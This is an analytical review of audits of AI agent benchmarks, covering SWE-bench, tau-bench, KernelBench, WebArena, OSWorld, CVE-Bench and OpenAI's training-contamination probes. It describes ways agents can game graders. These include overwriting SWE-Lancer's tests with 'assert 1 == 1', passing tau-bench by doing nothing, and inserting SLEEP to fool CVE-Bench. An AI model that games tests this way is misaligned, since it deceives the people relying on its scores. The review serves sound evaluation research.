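UTBoost, like several other methods, looks for tests on which the agent's patch and the reference solution behave differently. If the reference solution is correct, every wrong patch must differ from it on some input, but many correct patches also differ from it.

Wang, Pradel and Liu measured how often patches that pass the tests behave differently from the reference patch. Their tool, PatchDiff, traces which functions a patch affects, then prompts GPT-4o mini with both patches and the surrounding code to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It discards any test that passes only some of the time on both patches. PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 passing patches (29.6%).

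Wang et al. then sampled 77 of these and tried to decide whether each patch was wrong. One of them compared the patch with the issue, the reference solution and the test results, and consulted a colleague in ambiguous cases.

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 (29%) |
| Correct | 4 (5%) |
| Impossible to decide | 51 (66%) |

The differences in the four correct patches were harmless for two reasons. In two cases, the reference solution also made a change unrelated to the issue. In the other two, the test used an input for which the program has no defined behaviour.

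One of the 51 undecidable patches is for matplotlib, where saving a figure to a file crashed because the "canvas" that draws the figure on screen cannot be saved. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out when saving and sets it to empty on loading, which is common practice. The reference solution stops storing the canvas and looks it up whenever the program needs it, so it remains available after loading. A test that checks for the canvas after loading would distinguish the two patches. But the issue only reports the crash and doesn't specify whether the canvas should be available after loading, so the test would enforce a choice that the original programmer happened to make.

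Adopting that test would replace a possible false acceptance with a likely false rejection. Tests that a language model writes from the reference solution can be too strict, the same problem that OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes in the original tests.

From the 22 clearly wrong patches, Wang et al. estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong and that this inflates the three systems' scores by 6.4 points (their abstract says 6.2). In effect, they treat every undecidable patch as correct. If all of those patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. This range comes almost entirely from vague issues, so a better tool for finding differences would not narrow it much.

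Half of the 22 wrong patches had already failed the projects' own tests. The sample is small, and one person made most of the judgments. Still, the finding that two thirds of the cases were undecidable is believable, because many issues specify very little.

*Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), a research roadmap, describes the 29.6% as fixes that "introduced behavioral regressions or were incorrect". But Wang and his co-authors found only that these patches behaved differently from the reference solution, and they could confirm a fault in fewer than a third of those they checked.

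The same question applies to the largest study, in which Yu and colleagues report that about one in five passing patches on SWE-bench Verified is wrong. They used GPT-5 to write tests in two rounds. In the first, it works from the issue, the reference solution and the original tests, removes requirements that seem specific to the reference solution, and adds tests for related code that no existing test runs. In the second, it creates subtly wrong versions of the reference solution that still pass, then writes tests to catch them. Three language models vote on whether each of these versions behaves differently from the reference solution. If they vote that it doesn't but a test still rejects it, GPT-5 loosens the test.

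These tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%), in 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

The second round is a clever way to find weak tests because it doesn't depend on an agent making a particular mistake. But it judges correctness by equivalence to the reference solution, an assumption that failed in the matplotlib case. The researchers' opening example shows the problem. A Django issue asks for a change in how the program passes a database password to PostgreSQL. The reference solution converts the password to text first, and 25 agents' patches don't, so they fail when a test supplies a number instead. Converting it is sensible, but the issue as the researchers summarise it doesn't mention passwords that aren't text.

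Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, found 53 tasks whose tests fitted the reference solution too closely, and corrected them. Excluding those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%, and the average fall in score from 14.6 points to 11.2. They also classified 100 of the rejected patches by cause, attributing 47 to logic errors, 35 to incomplete fixes, and smaller numbers to mistakes such as using the wrong data type. None of the named categories covers patches whose correctness the issue leaves open, although two thirds of the differences that Wang and colleagues examined were of that kind.

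The studies used different agents and ways of finding patches to inspect, so fewer patches here may belong in the missing "cannot tell" category. The 19.8% figure would still be more convincing if people who had not built the tests had judged a random sample of the rejected patches with that category available.

### Asking the maintainers

When an issue leaves a choice open, the project's maintainers are best placed to judge a patch. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports their decisions on 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR's counts imply that 265 of the patches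 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub as they would any contribution, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave the main reason for each rejection. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which it had not asked the agents to write.

Some disagreement between reviewers is normal, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human-written fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68%. To adjust for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. The share of tasks solved was still 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests, and METR concludes that roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

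That half is not a false acceptance rate, because maintainers reject some patches only for poor code quality, such as verbose code or a style that doesn't match the project's. By the benchmark's standard, an automatic grader that passes a correct but poorly written patch has not made a mistake. Maintainers also reject patches that don't fix the issue or that break other code, and better tests might catch those failures. The reasons for rejection also changed between models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced 3.5, more patches passed the tests but failed to do what the issue asked. With Claude Opus 4, more of the rejections were only for code quality, and Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.

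METR's error margins understate the uncertainty in the 68% baseline because they don't account for its small sample of 47 human patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which by a rough calculation would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The baseline may also be too high if maintainers recognised fixes that were already in their code, making the models look worse by comparison. In addition, maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and each model had one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models can't write patches that maintainers would merge.

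METR also had the maintainers review the 31 patches that had failed the tests, which covered 27 tasks. They found a valid patch for only one task. This would suggest that false rejections are rare in SWE-bench Verified, but METR did not choose those patches at random, and 27 tasks from three projects are too few to weigh against OpenAI's later audit of the tasks that models kept failing.

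## The 2025 Agentic Benchmark Checklist and its audit of ten benchmarks

The audits so far all examined SWE-bench, one task or patch at a time. In July 2025, Zhu and colleagues compiled a 43-item checklist for makers of agentic benchmarks, scored ten popular benchmarks against it, and ran experiments to measure the effect of the worst faults. The team included researchers from several American universities, Oxford, Amazon and the British government's AI safety institute. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted the work for its 2025 benchmarks track under a slightly different title, *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). The abstracts of both versions give the same two headline figures, which are easy to misread. Faults in benchmarks can distort estimates of agents' performance by "up to 100% in relative terms", and the checklist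 reduced the overestimation in one benchmark, CVE-Bench, by 33%.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues describe an evaluation as two links, one from the agent's ability to its success at the task and one from that success to the grader's result. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark's designers want to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader returns a pass if and only if the agent succeeded.

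Each condition is an "if and only if", so it can fail in two ways. Task validity fails when a capable agent cannot succeed, for example because a website stops answering after too many requests, or when an agent without the ability can succeed through a shortcut. Outcome validity fails when grading rejects a correct result or accepts an incorrect one. The low-coverage tests in SWE-bench violate outcome validity, while an issue too vague for any engineer to know what to do violates task validity.

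### How Zhu and colleagues built the checklist

Zhu and colleagues looked for important benchmarks in the model announcements and technical reports that eight AI companies published between January 2024 and March 2025, and added benchmarks that had won awards at academic conferences. Of the resulting 78, they kept the 17 whose tasks need several steps of reasoning or require the agent to run commands.

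The checklist also draws on its developers' experience of building benchmarks, good practice in the 17 benchmarks, faults reported by others, and standard advice from fields such as software testing. One reported fault was in KernelBench, which tests whether models can write fast programs for graphics chips. The harness left the correct answer in the chip's memory, where a submitted program could read it. The checklist therefore has an item on clearing leftover data between runs.

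A list made this way should be good at catching known faults but is less likely to catch new ones. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be exhaustive and that more capable agents may cause problems they did not foresee.

Twenty of the 43 items concern outcome validity, ten concern task validity, and thirteen concern how the benchmark's makers report its results. A benchmark scores 1 on each item it satisfies and 0 otherwise, and its score for each of these three parts is the average over the items that apply. The task and reporting items apply to every benchmark. The outcome items depend on the grading method, so two apply to SWE-bench Verified and ten apply to WebArena, which mixes four grading methods.

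Several outcome items in UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* deal with graders that search the agent's reply for a string. One covers negation, because a grader looking for "refundable" may also accept "not refundable". Another covers agents that list every possible answer, since one of them will be right, and a third covers answers that are too easy to guess. When a benchmark uses tests to grade code, under the checklist a person should check the tests, and the benchmark's makers should also measure the tests' quality with an objective metric, such as the share of the code that the tests run.

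Some benchmarks compare the final state of the environment with an expected state. The expected states should include every legitimate result, so that an agent that succeeds in an unusual way still passes. The grader should also check for unwanted changes, because an agent might book the right flight but cancel someone else's. The expected state should be complex enough that trivial actions cannot produce it.

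The task-validity items include isolating the agent from the answers, avoiding live websites, and supplying an "oracle solver", a program that solves every task automatically. Another item requires an implementation without exploitable loopholes, for which Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, there may be a shortcut.

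The last reporting item may be the most useful. It calls for results from a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing, which takes almost no resources to run. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA earned the point, because its makers had reported how well a search engine did.

### The scores of the ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues chose ten of the 17 benchmarks to audit, all open-source, favoring popular ones and variety in what they test. The counts below are sums of the item scores in the paper's appendix.

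| Benchmark | What the agent does | Outcome items met | Task items met | Reporting items met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes issues in Python projects | 1 of 2 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 13 |
| SWE-Lancer | Does freelance software jobs | 2 of 4 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 13 |
| KernelBench | Writes fast code for graphics chips | 0 of 3 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 13 |
| BIRD | Turns questions into database queries | 2 of 4 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 13 |
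| Cybench | Solves cybersecurity challenges | 2 of 2 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 13 |
| MLE-bench | Enters machine-learning competitions | 1 of 1 | 9 of 10 | 12 of 13 |
| GAIA | Answers questions as a general assistant | 2 of 2 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 13 |
| τ-bench | Handles customer-service requests | 4 of 8 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 13 |
| WebArena | Uses websites | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 13 |
| OSWorld | Uses a desktop computer | 2 of 3 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 13 |

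Seven of the ten benchmarks fall short on outcome validity, seven on task validity, and all ten on reporting. A benchmark falls short in a category if it misses even one item, so these totals do not show how many tasks are faulty. MLE-bench misses one task-validity item because its prompt does not name the versions of tools such as Python. WebArena misses six, including the one on loopholes, but both benchmarks count equally toward the seven.

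Daniel Kang, one of the paper's authors, summarized the task-validity result in a blog post, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, as seven of ten benchmarks containing "shortcuts or impossible tasks". This claim is stronger than the scores support, because benchmarks also lost points for missing version numbers, which are neither shortcuts nor impossible tasks.

Some of the scores are odd. τ-bench is the paper's main example of a failure of task validity, yet it gets full marks for task validity, including the point for having no exploitable loopholes. Counting it as a failure would raise the count from seven to eight. In the main text, Zhu and colleagues criticise WebArena for using a language model as a judge without validating its accuracy, but in the appendix they give WebArena the point for validating the judge, because its makers had measured the judge's accuracy. They also give SWE-bench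 Verified the point for checked tests, though their explanation is that the tests come from GitHub and that the benchmark's makers mention no process for verifying them.

Many of the points seem to rest on what a benchmark's own paper claims. OSWorld gets the points for correct reference answers and solvable tasks because its makers say people verified both. SWE-bench Verified gets the point for solvable tasks because each has a pull request that solved the issue, but this doesn't show that the tests would accept other correct answers. The checklist is a quick way to find design faults, and Zhu and colleagues backed up the main ones with experiments, but full marks in a column are weak evidence that the individual tasks are sound.

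Cybench is the only benchmark with full marks on both kinds of validity. Andy Zhang, the first author of the Cybench paper, also co-wrote the checklist. An outside scorer would have been better, though the overlap doesn't make the scores wrong.

### An agent that does nothing on τ-bench

τ-bench puts the agent in the role of a customer-service worker for an airline or a shop. The agent has a set of rules to follow and a database of bookings or orders, and it talks to a customer. One kind of task goes as follows.

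1. A customer asks the agent to cancel a ticket and refund the money.
2. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable, and refuse.
3. A correct refusal changes nothing, so the expected database at the end is the same as the database at the start.
4. After the conversation, the grader compares the actual database with the expected one. In some tasks it also searches the agent's replies for a required piece of text, but this task has none.
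5. If the databases match, the agent passes.

The grader never checks whether step 2 happened. Three agents that behave very differently would get these grades:

| Agent | What it does | Database afterwards | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Looks up the ticket and refuses | Unchanged | Pass |
| Empty | Ends at once without a word | Unchanged | Pass |
| Careless | Cancels the ticket and pays the refund | Changed | Fail |

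An empty agent scores 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks, because those are the shares of tasks with an impossible request. Zhu and colleagues compare the 38% with the 35% scored by a GPT-4o agent. Elsewhere the same team compares it with a different model. In Zhu's NeurIPS slides the model is OpenAI's o3-mini-high, also at 35%, and in a talk it is o4-mini-high.

τ-bench results include pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task. For ordinary agents this tends to fall as *k* grows, because they are inconsistent. An agent that does nothing gets the same result every time, so its pass^k is 38% for any *k*, and it would compare even better with real agents on this measure.

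A second trivial agent prints the whole database. It passes every task the empty agent passes, plus a few whose required text appears word for word in the database. These extra tasks are 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, so the agent scores 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail.

Zhu and colleagues say that the fault overestimates performance by 38%, but that figure applies only to the empty agent. A real agent that passes a refund task may have looked up the ticket and refused for the right reason, in which case its score is correct. The tasks also catch agents that break the rules. An agent that scores 35% must have failed some of the 38% of tasks that doing nothing would have passed, presumably by changing bookings it should have left alone. For a weak agent, though, passes from giving up, crashing or getting stuck could be a large part of the score.

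One obvious repair is for the grader to require some sign that the agent dealt with the request, such as looking up the right ticket before refusing. Another is for the makers to publish the empty agent's score alongside the others as a baseline.

Which kind of validity this case violates depends on what counts as success. If success means leaving the booking unchanged, the task is at fault, because the empty agent succeeded without the ability being tested. The outcome check is at fault if success means handling the customer's request properly, because the grader passed an agent that had failed. The paper's main text treats the case as a fault in the task, but its scoring counts it as a fault in the outcome check, where τ-bench loses points for guessable answers and trivially reachable states.

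### Replacing the tests in SWE-Lancer

The 100% figure in the paper's abstract probably comes from SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance software jobs. The agent works by running Python scripts, which can read and write files anywhere in its environment, including where the tests are stored. The tests are in a password-protected ZIP archive, but the password only hides the contents of the files. Anyone can list the file names and replace a file without the password.

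An agent can therefore find the tests by name and replace each of them with a line that is always true, such as `assert 1 == 1`. The grader then runs the replaced tests and reports a pass. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent doing this scores 100% without solving any of the jobs. SWE-Lancer's developers chose tests that imitate a user's whole session partly because those are harder to game, but this doesn't prevent an agent from replacing the tests.

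The fault would have raised a real model's score only if the model had tampered with the archive. The designers can easily fix it by adding the tests after the agent has finished.

### Testing graphics-chip programs on random numbers

In KernelBench, the agent receives code written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and has to write a faster version as a kernel, a program that runs directly on a graphics chip. The grader uses fuzz testing, which means it runs the original and the kernel on the same random numbers and compares the outputs.

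Random inputs are a poor test for some functions. For example, the KernelBench-style function relu(*x* − 2) subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero. If the random inputs all lie between 0 and 1, the correct output is always zero, so a kernel that ignores its input and returns zeros would pass, although it would be wrong for *x* = 3.

In Zhu and colleagues' second example, mean(softmax(*x*)), the fault is in the task rather than the test inputs, because the task doesn't require the agent to compute anything. Softmax turns a list of *n* numbers into *n* positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/*n*. A kernel that returns 1/*n* without using the values in *x* is correct for every input, so no choice of test inputs could make it fail.

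The harness has two other weaknesses. It varies the input's values but not its shape or memory layout, so a kernel that fails on other shapes can pass. It also runs the reference program first, in the same process as the agent's kernel, which left the correct answer in memory.

To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues used kernels that Sakana AI's agent had generated. They had OpenAI's o3-mini look for flaws in three kernels for each task in KernelBench's first level and write a test for each flaw. After checking the tests by hand, they ran them on all of Sakana's kernels. They conclude that KernelBench overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

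In a November 2025 talk, Kang described the result slightly differently, saying that 31% of the Sakana kernels that KernelBench had graded as correct were wrong. The two statements are equivalent only if every kernel in the set had passed KernelBench's tests, which would be true if Sakana released only kernels that passed. Either way, the figure describes the output of one company's agent, not the share of KernelBench's tasks that are faulty, and another agent's kernels could have more bugs or fewer.

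As in the SWE-bench studies, some tests may be too strict. If a prompt shows an input of one shape, a kernel that works only for that shape may be acceptable, and a test with another shape would wrongly fail it. Checking by hand should have removed the worst of these tests, but some of the 31% may be kernels that met the prompt's requirements.

### WebArena's answers and OSWorld's websites

WebArena consists of tasks on copies of common kinds of websites, such as a shop, a forum or a map. In one task, a user wants to know how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which adds up to 53, and the language model acting as judge accepted it.

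The judge also accepts an empty reply when the expected answer is "N/A", so an agent that does nothing passes about 4.4% of the tasks. Where the grader searches for a string, it ignores everything else in the reply, so an agent can pass by copying out large parts of a page. Zhu and colleagues estimate that these faults raise scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points, which is much less than for τ-bench and KernelBench and hardly matters for most purposes.

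OSWorld is the only benchmark whose scores the audit found to be too low. Its agents operate a virtual desktop, and some tasks involve the Chrome browser and live websites. The grader checks these tasks by looking for particular elements in the page's code. In one task, it searches for an element of the class `search-date`, which the website's owner has since removed, so an agent that does everything right still fails.

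Zhu and colleagues found that such changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. They report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points. But 13 of 46 is 28%, so 28 points is the most any agent could lose, and the true loss is smaller if UI-TARS would have failed any of the 13 tasks anyway.

The 28% figure also covers only OSWorld's Chrome section, a limit that Kang's blog post doesn't mention. OSWorld has 361 tasks in total, according to Epoch AI, so the 13 broken ones could lower an agent's overall score by at most 3.6 percentage points. Other sections may well have had broken tasks too.

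Like τ-bench, OSWorld deliberately includes impossible tasks. They make up about 8% of the total, usually because the instructions call for something the application can't do. OSWorld's designers handled these better, since the agent is supposed to state that the task is infeasible and saying nothing isn't enough. An agent that declared every task infeasible could still score about 8%, but readers can at least account for this because they know the share of impossible tasks.

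### Allowing for wrong reference answers in BIRD

Each BIRD question comes with a reference query, and the grader compares its results with those of the agent's query. One question is which country has the smallest population. If two countries tie, a query could reasonably return one or both, but only one of those results would match the reference.

Zhu and colleagues use BIRD to show what good reporting would look like. Their example has an error rate for the reference queries of 11.65%, and a formula that turns an agent's measured score *p₀* and the error rate *e* into an estimate of its true success rate:

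*e* + (1 − 2*e*) × *p₀*

Reporting an error rate next to a score is a good idea, but this formula can adjust the score in the wrong direction. If a perfect agent takes the benchmark and every wrong reference makes the grader reject its correct answer, it scores 100% − 11.65% = 88.35%. The formula then estimates its true success rate as 0.1165 + 0.767 × 0.8835, or about 79%, when the true rate is 100%.

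The formula is wrong because it assumes passes and failures are equally likely to be mistakes, whereas a strong agent's mistaken grades are nearly all failures. It is more natural to assume that right and wrong answers are misgraded at the same rate. The correction is then (*p₀* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*), which gives 100% for the perfect agent. This is probably still too crude. A wrong query can return the right rows by luck, and the SQL expert in the same example scored 92.96%, which would be impossible if every faulty reference led to a rejection and the same error rate held for the questions the expert answered.

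### Repairing CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues also tried the checklist on CVE-Bench, a benchmark they were still developing. It tests whether agents can attack web applications through real security weaknesses. The grader checks whether the agent has succeeded in one of several kinds of attack, such as making the site unavailable.

One of these attacks is a time-based SQL injection. The attacker slips a command into a database query that makes the database pause if some condition is true, for example if a password begins with "a". By timing the responses to queries with different conditions, the attacker can work out the database's contents without seeing them. CVE-Bench's grader looked for the word `SLEEP`, the pause command, in the database's log, so agents passed by putting `SLEEP` anywhere in a query, even where the database would not run it as a command. Zhu and colleagues found that this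 overestimated performance by 32.5% and changed the check.

In a second attack, the agent must get the web application to send a request to a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether the server had received a request. In trial runs, agents passed this check so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug. They found that agents could contact the server directly, without attacking anything, because both were on the same internal network. After the researchers blocked these direct requests, agents' success rates fell by 10%.

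The 33% in the abstract is evidently the 32.5% from the first repair, rounded up. Zhu and colleagues specify that the figure is absolute, so agents' measured success had been about 33 percentage points too high; it doesn't mean that a third of the overestimation went away. Security experts confirmed the result. The example is useful because both faults were in a benchmark by people who were thinking hard about this problem, and they found the second only by running agents and examining suspicious successes.

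### Corrected releases

OSWorld has had the most thorough repair. XLANG Lab, which maintains it, released OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version with more than 300 fixes for changed websites, ambiguous instructions and unreliable graders. The group also moved the benchmark to cloud computers, which cut a full run from over ten hours to minutes, and set up a public platform that runs agents under the same conditions so that their scores are comparable.

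Zhu and colleagues reported 13 broken tasks in OSWorld. Some of the 300 fixes may concern the same task, but the gap is large enough to suggest that they found only a small part of the problems. The faults included ambiguous instructions, although the checklist had given OSWorld full marks for solvable tasks based on its developers' claims. Epoch AI dates a major release of OSWorld to July 2025, the month the checklist appeared, so the repairs were probably well under way before the maintainers could have read it. XLANG Lab thanks several institutions for feedback and help with the fixes.

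The repaired version still depends on services and websites that the maintainers don't control. On 28 July 2025, XLANG Lab warned on its *OSWorld* site that eight tasks involving Google Drive, about 2% of the benchmark, may fail during setup because of changed network addresses, even for users who follow the instructions. Tasks that rely on live websites will also keep breaking as the sites change, unless someone keeps repairing the tasks or replaces the sites with frozen copies, as the checklist recommends.

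Repairs can also make scores harder to compare. Epoch AI warns that OSWorld's instructions keep changing, which makes comparisons over time "of uncertain value". If an agent scored 40% before the fixes and its successor scored 60% after them, some of the gain may come from tasks whose graders used to reject correct work. Rerunning the old agent on the new version avoids this problem. This is easy for an open model but sometimes impossible for a commercial one that its developer has withdrawn. XLANG Lab has since made OSWorld 2.0, but Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page describes it as a separate and harder benchmark. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, and its grader checks many intermediate points instead of giving one verdict at the end.

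The checklist's findings on τ-bench and WebArena describe the versions that were public in mid-2025, and Zhu and colleagues warn that later revisions may give different results. Running an agent that does nothing would show whether τ²-bench or a newer release of WebArena still gives credit for inaction. Zhu and colleagues accept new exploits and fixes for existing benchmarks in their public code repository. Fixing the known faults doesn't rule out others, and in 2026 the BenchJack team found new ways to score on WebArena and OSWorld without doing the tasks.

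## OpenAI's 2026 audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the benchmark to find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, reports that many of the tasks models still failed had tests that reject correct code, and that models had seen some of the solutions during training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. In July, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

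### The tasks that o3 kept failing

OpenAI's February audit covered the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault an engineer flagged. The 2024 campaign had no such second check.

The task counts and the last column below follow from OpenAI's percentages.

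| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests of functions the prompt doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The 59.4% is the share of the 138 reviewed tasks that were judged faulty. If the reviewers were right about the 82 tasks, at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified is faulty, and the true share is probably higher because nobody reviewed the other 362 tasks.

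All 82 tasks had passed the 2024 campaign. Although the campaign was strict, at least one in six tasks in the resulting benchmark was faulty.

It isn't clear how unfair the 82 tasks are. OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. But it doesn't define "consistently", so the 138 tasks that o3 didn't consistently solve might include some that it solved in half its runs. The tests for such a task could reject some correct solutions, but not all of them.

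### A missing name and two missing issues

OpenAI's example of an overly strict test comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a project. A user complained that pyreverse ignores type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. When the code marked `a` as text, the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

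The programmer who fixed the issue wrote a new function, `get_annotation`, and the hidden test file starts by importing it. The issue never mentions that name, so the test file crashes on a correct fix that uses another one, as in the attrs task with `to_bool`. The filter that Jimenez and colleagues intended for such cases and the 2024 annotators both missed this task.

The other example is a SymPy task about the function `nthroot_mod`, which looks for numbers *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. According to the issue, the function misses the answer 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. For example, with *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, both *a* and 0⁵ leave a remainder of 0, so 0 should be among the answers.

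Fixing the missing 0 takes a small change. But the original pull request resolved three issues with `nthroot_mod`, and it also made the function work when *p* is not prime. The SWE-bench prompt contains only the issue about the missing 0, while the tests cover all three. OpenAI reports that models often fix the described bug and then fail the tests for the other two issues.

Adding one sentence to the prompt would repair the pylint task. Repairing the SymPy task would require adding the two missing issues or removing some tests. In February, OpenAI called the pylint kind of test "narrow" and the SymPy kind "wide". By July, it had changed the category names to overly strict tests and underspecified prompts.

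### What the choice of tasks leaves out

Reviewing the tasks a model fails is an efficient way to find false rejections, because an unfair test makes good models fail, but it is a poor way to find false acceptances. If a test checks too little, a model can pass with a wrong or incomplete fix, so o3 would tend to pass the task repeatedly, leaving it among the 362 that nobody reviewed. The UTBoost study supports this, since the tasks where it found inadequate tests had more than 22 passing patches each on average.

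The audit therefore gives no estimate of how many tasks accept incorrect patches. The studies of passing patches could not detect tasks that wrongly reject every agent's patch, because those tasks have no passing patches to inspect.

The audit can also miss overly strict tests that o3 passed every time, perhaps by guessing or remembering a name. Some of the gap between 16.4% and the 23% that Aggarwal and Hu's language-model judges found may come from such tasks, and some from the judges' mistakes.

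METR's maintainers found hardly any valid patches among the failed ones, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding of unfair tests. But a test that rejects correct solutions can also reject wrong ones, such as a patch from an agent that misunderstood the issue.

### Testing models for contamination

OpenAI had suspected since 2024 that models had seen SWE-bench's tasks in training, and it first noticed signs of this in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning dated the parameter's addition to Django to "around 4.1 or 4.2" and gave "Hidden tests will check new behavior" as the reason to add it. The information about the parameter apparently came from Django's release notes, and the model had evidently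 also learned how such benchmarks work.

OpenAI then built an automated test for contamination. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to find out what they remembered about it.

1. GPT-5 received the task's ID, its description, the reference solution and the tests.
2. It questioned the model for up to 15 turns. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the model's reply, and adapt its approach to earlier answers.
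3. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained, from "none" to "strong".
4. For each strong case, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions.
5. People reviewed the strong cases that OpenAI published.

The fourth step matters because the examiner knew the answers. OpenAI found that all three models could reproduce the reference solution, or word-for-word details of the issue, for some tasks. It did not report how many of the 500 tasks were affected, so the test shows that contamination exists but not how common it is.

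Two of the three published examples are also weaker than OpenAI's descriptions of them. The task in the GPT-5.2 example is to stop Django from querying its database when someone tries to log in without a username. GPT-5 gave GPT-5.2 the task's ID and part of the issue's title, and GPT-5.2 produced a two-line fix that OpenAI calls the exact gold patch. The two lines match the gold patch but are in a different place. The gold patch first checks for the username under whatever name the site uses for it, such as an email field, and stops only if there is nothing there. GPT-5.2's version stops before that check, so it could refuse valid logins on a site that identifies people by email address. GPT-5.2 described its patch as approximate, and it looks more like a partial memory than a copy.

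In the Claude example, the fix for a task in Astropy, an astronomy library, deletes a few lines of code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted those lines and the comment above them word for word. But the lines and comment were in Astropy before the fix, so any agent working on the task can read them. GPT-5 had also mentioned in its question that the fix stops a certain automatic conversion. Claude's answer shows that it had seen Astropy's source code in training, which is expected and helps little with the task.

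The Gemini example is the most convincing. GPT-5 gave Gemini 3 Flash only the ID of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break. Gemini stated the problem and wrote out the rule for valid usernames that the fix introduced, with the correct line numbers.

When a model works on a task, it may not use everything that an examiner can extract from it in 15 attempts. The `edit_only` case is better evidence of what a model uses, because the memory came up in an ordinary attempt. OpenAI writes that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to succeed, but gives no figures.

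Ofir Press (2026), a co-author of SWE-bench, disputes the argument that benchmarks built from public data are invalid because models trained on the answers. In a June post, he argued that models don't memorize the answers, because scores on such benchmarks start at about 0%. This is decent evidence that having a project's code in the training data is not enough to solve its tasks. It is weaker evidence about 2026 models, which may retain far more of their training data. It also doesn't count against OpenAI's narrower point that, on a task with an unfair test, remembering a single name can decide whether a model passes.

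### How a remembered fix changes a score

GPT-5.2's results give a rough idea of how much memorized solutions can offset unfair tests in a score. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models and tracks published scores, lists GPT-5.2 at 80.0% on SWE-bench Verified, or 400 of the 500 tasks. Suppose the 31 almost impossible tasks it solved are all among the 82 faulty ones, and that it could not have solved any of them without having memorized the solution.

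| Way of counting | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 400 of 500 | 80.0% |
| Remembered solutions count as failures | 369 of 500 | 73.8% |
| Only the 418 tasks with no known fault | 369 of 418 | 88.3% |

A model with the same programming skill as GPT-5.2 that had not been trained on Django's release notes would score 73.8%, six points lower. Both models would score 88.3% on the tasks with no known fault. Even that figure may overstate GPT-5.2's skill, because it could have memorized solutions to those tasks too.

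If all 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%. Several models have higher reported scores. Morph lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, a figure from its developer, Anthropic. A model with that score fails only 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must pass at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers judged faulty.

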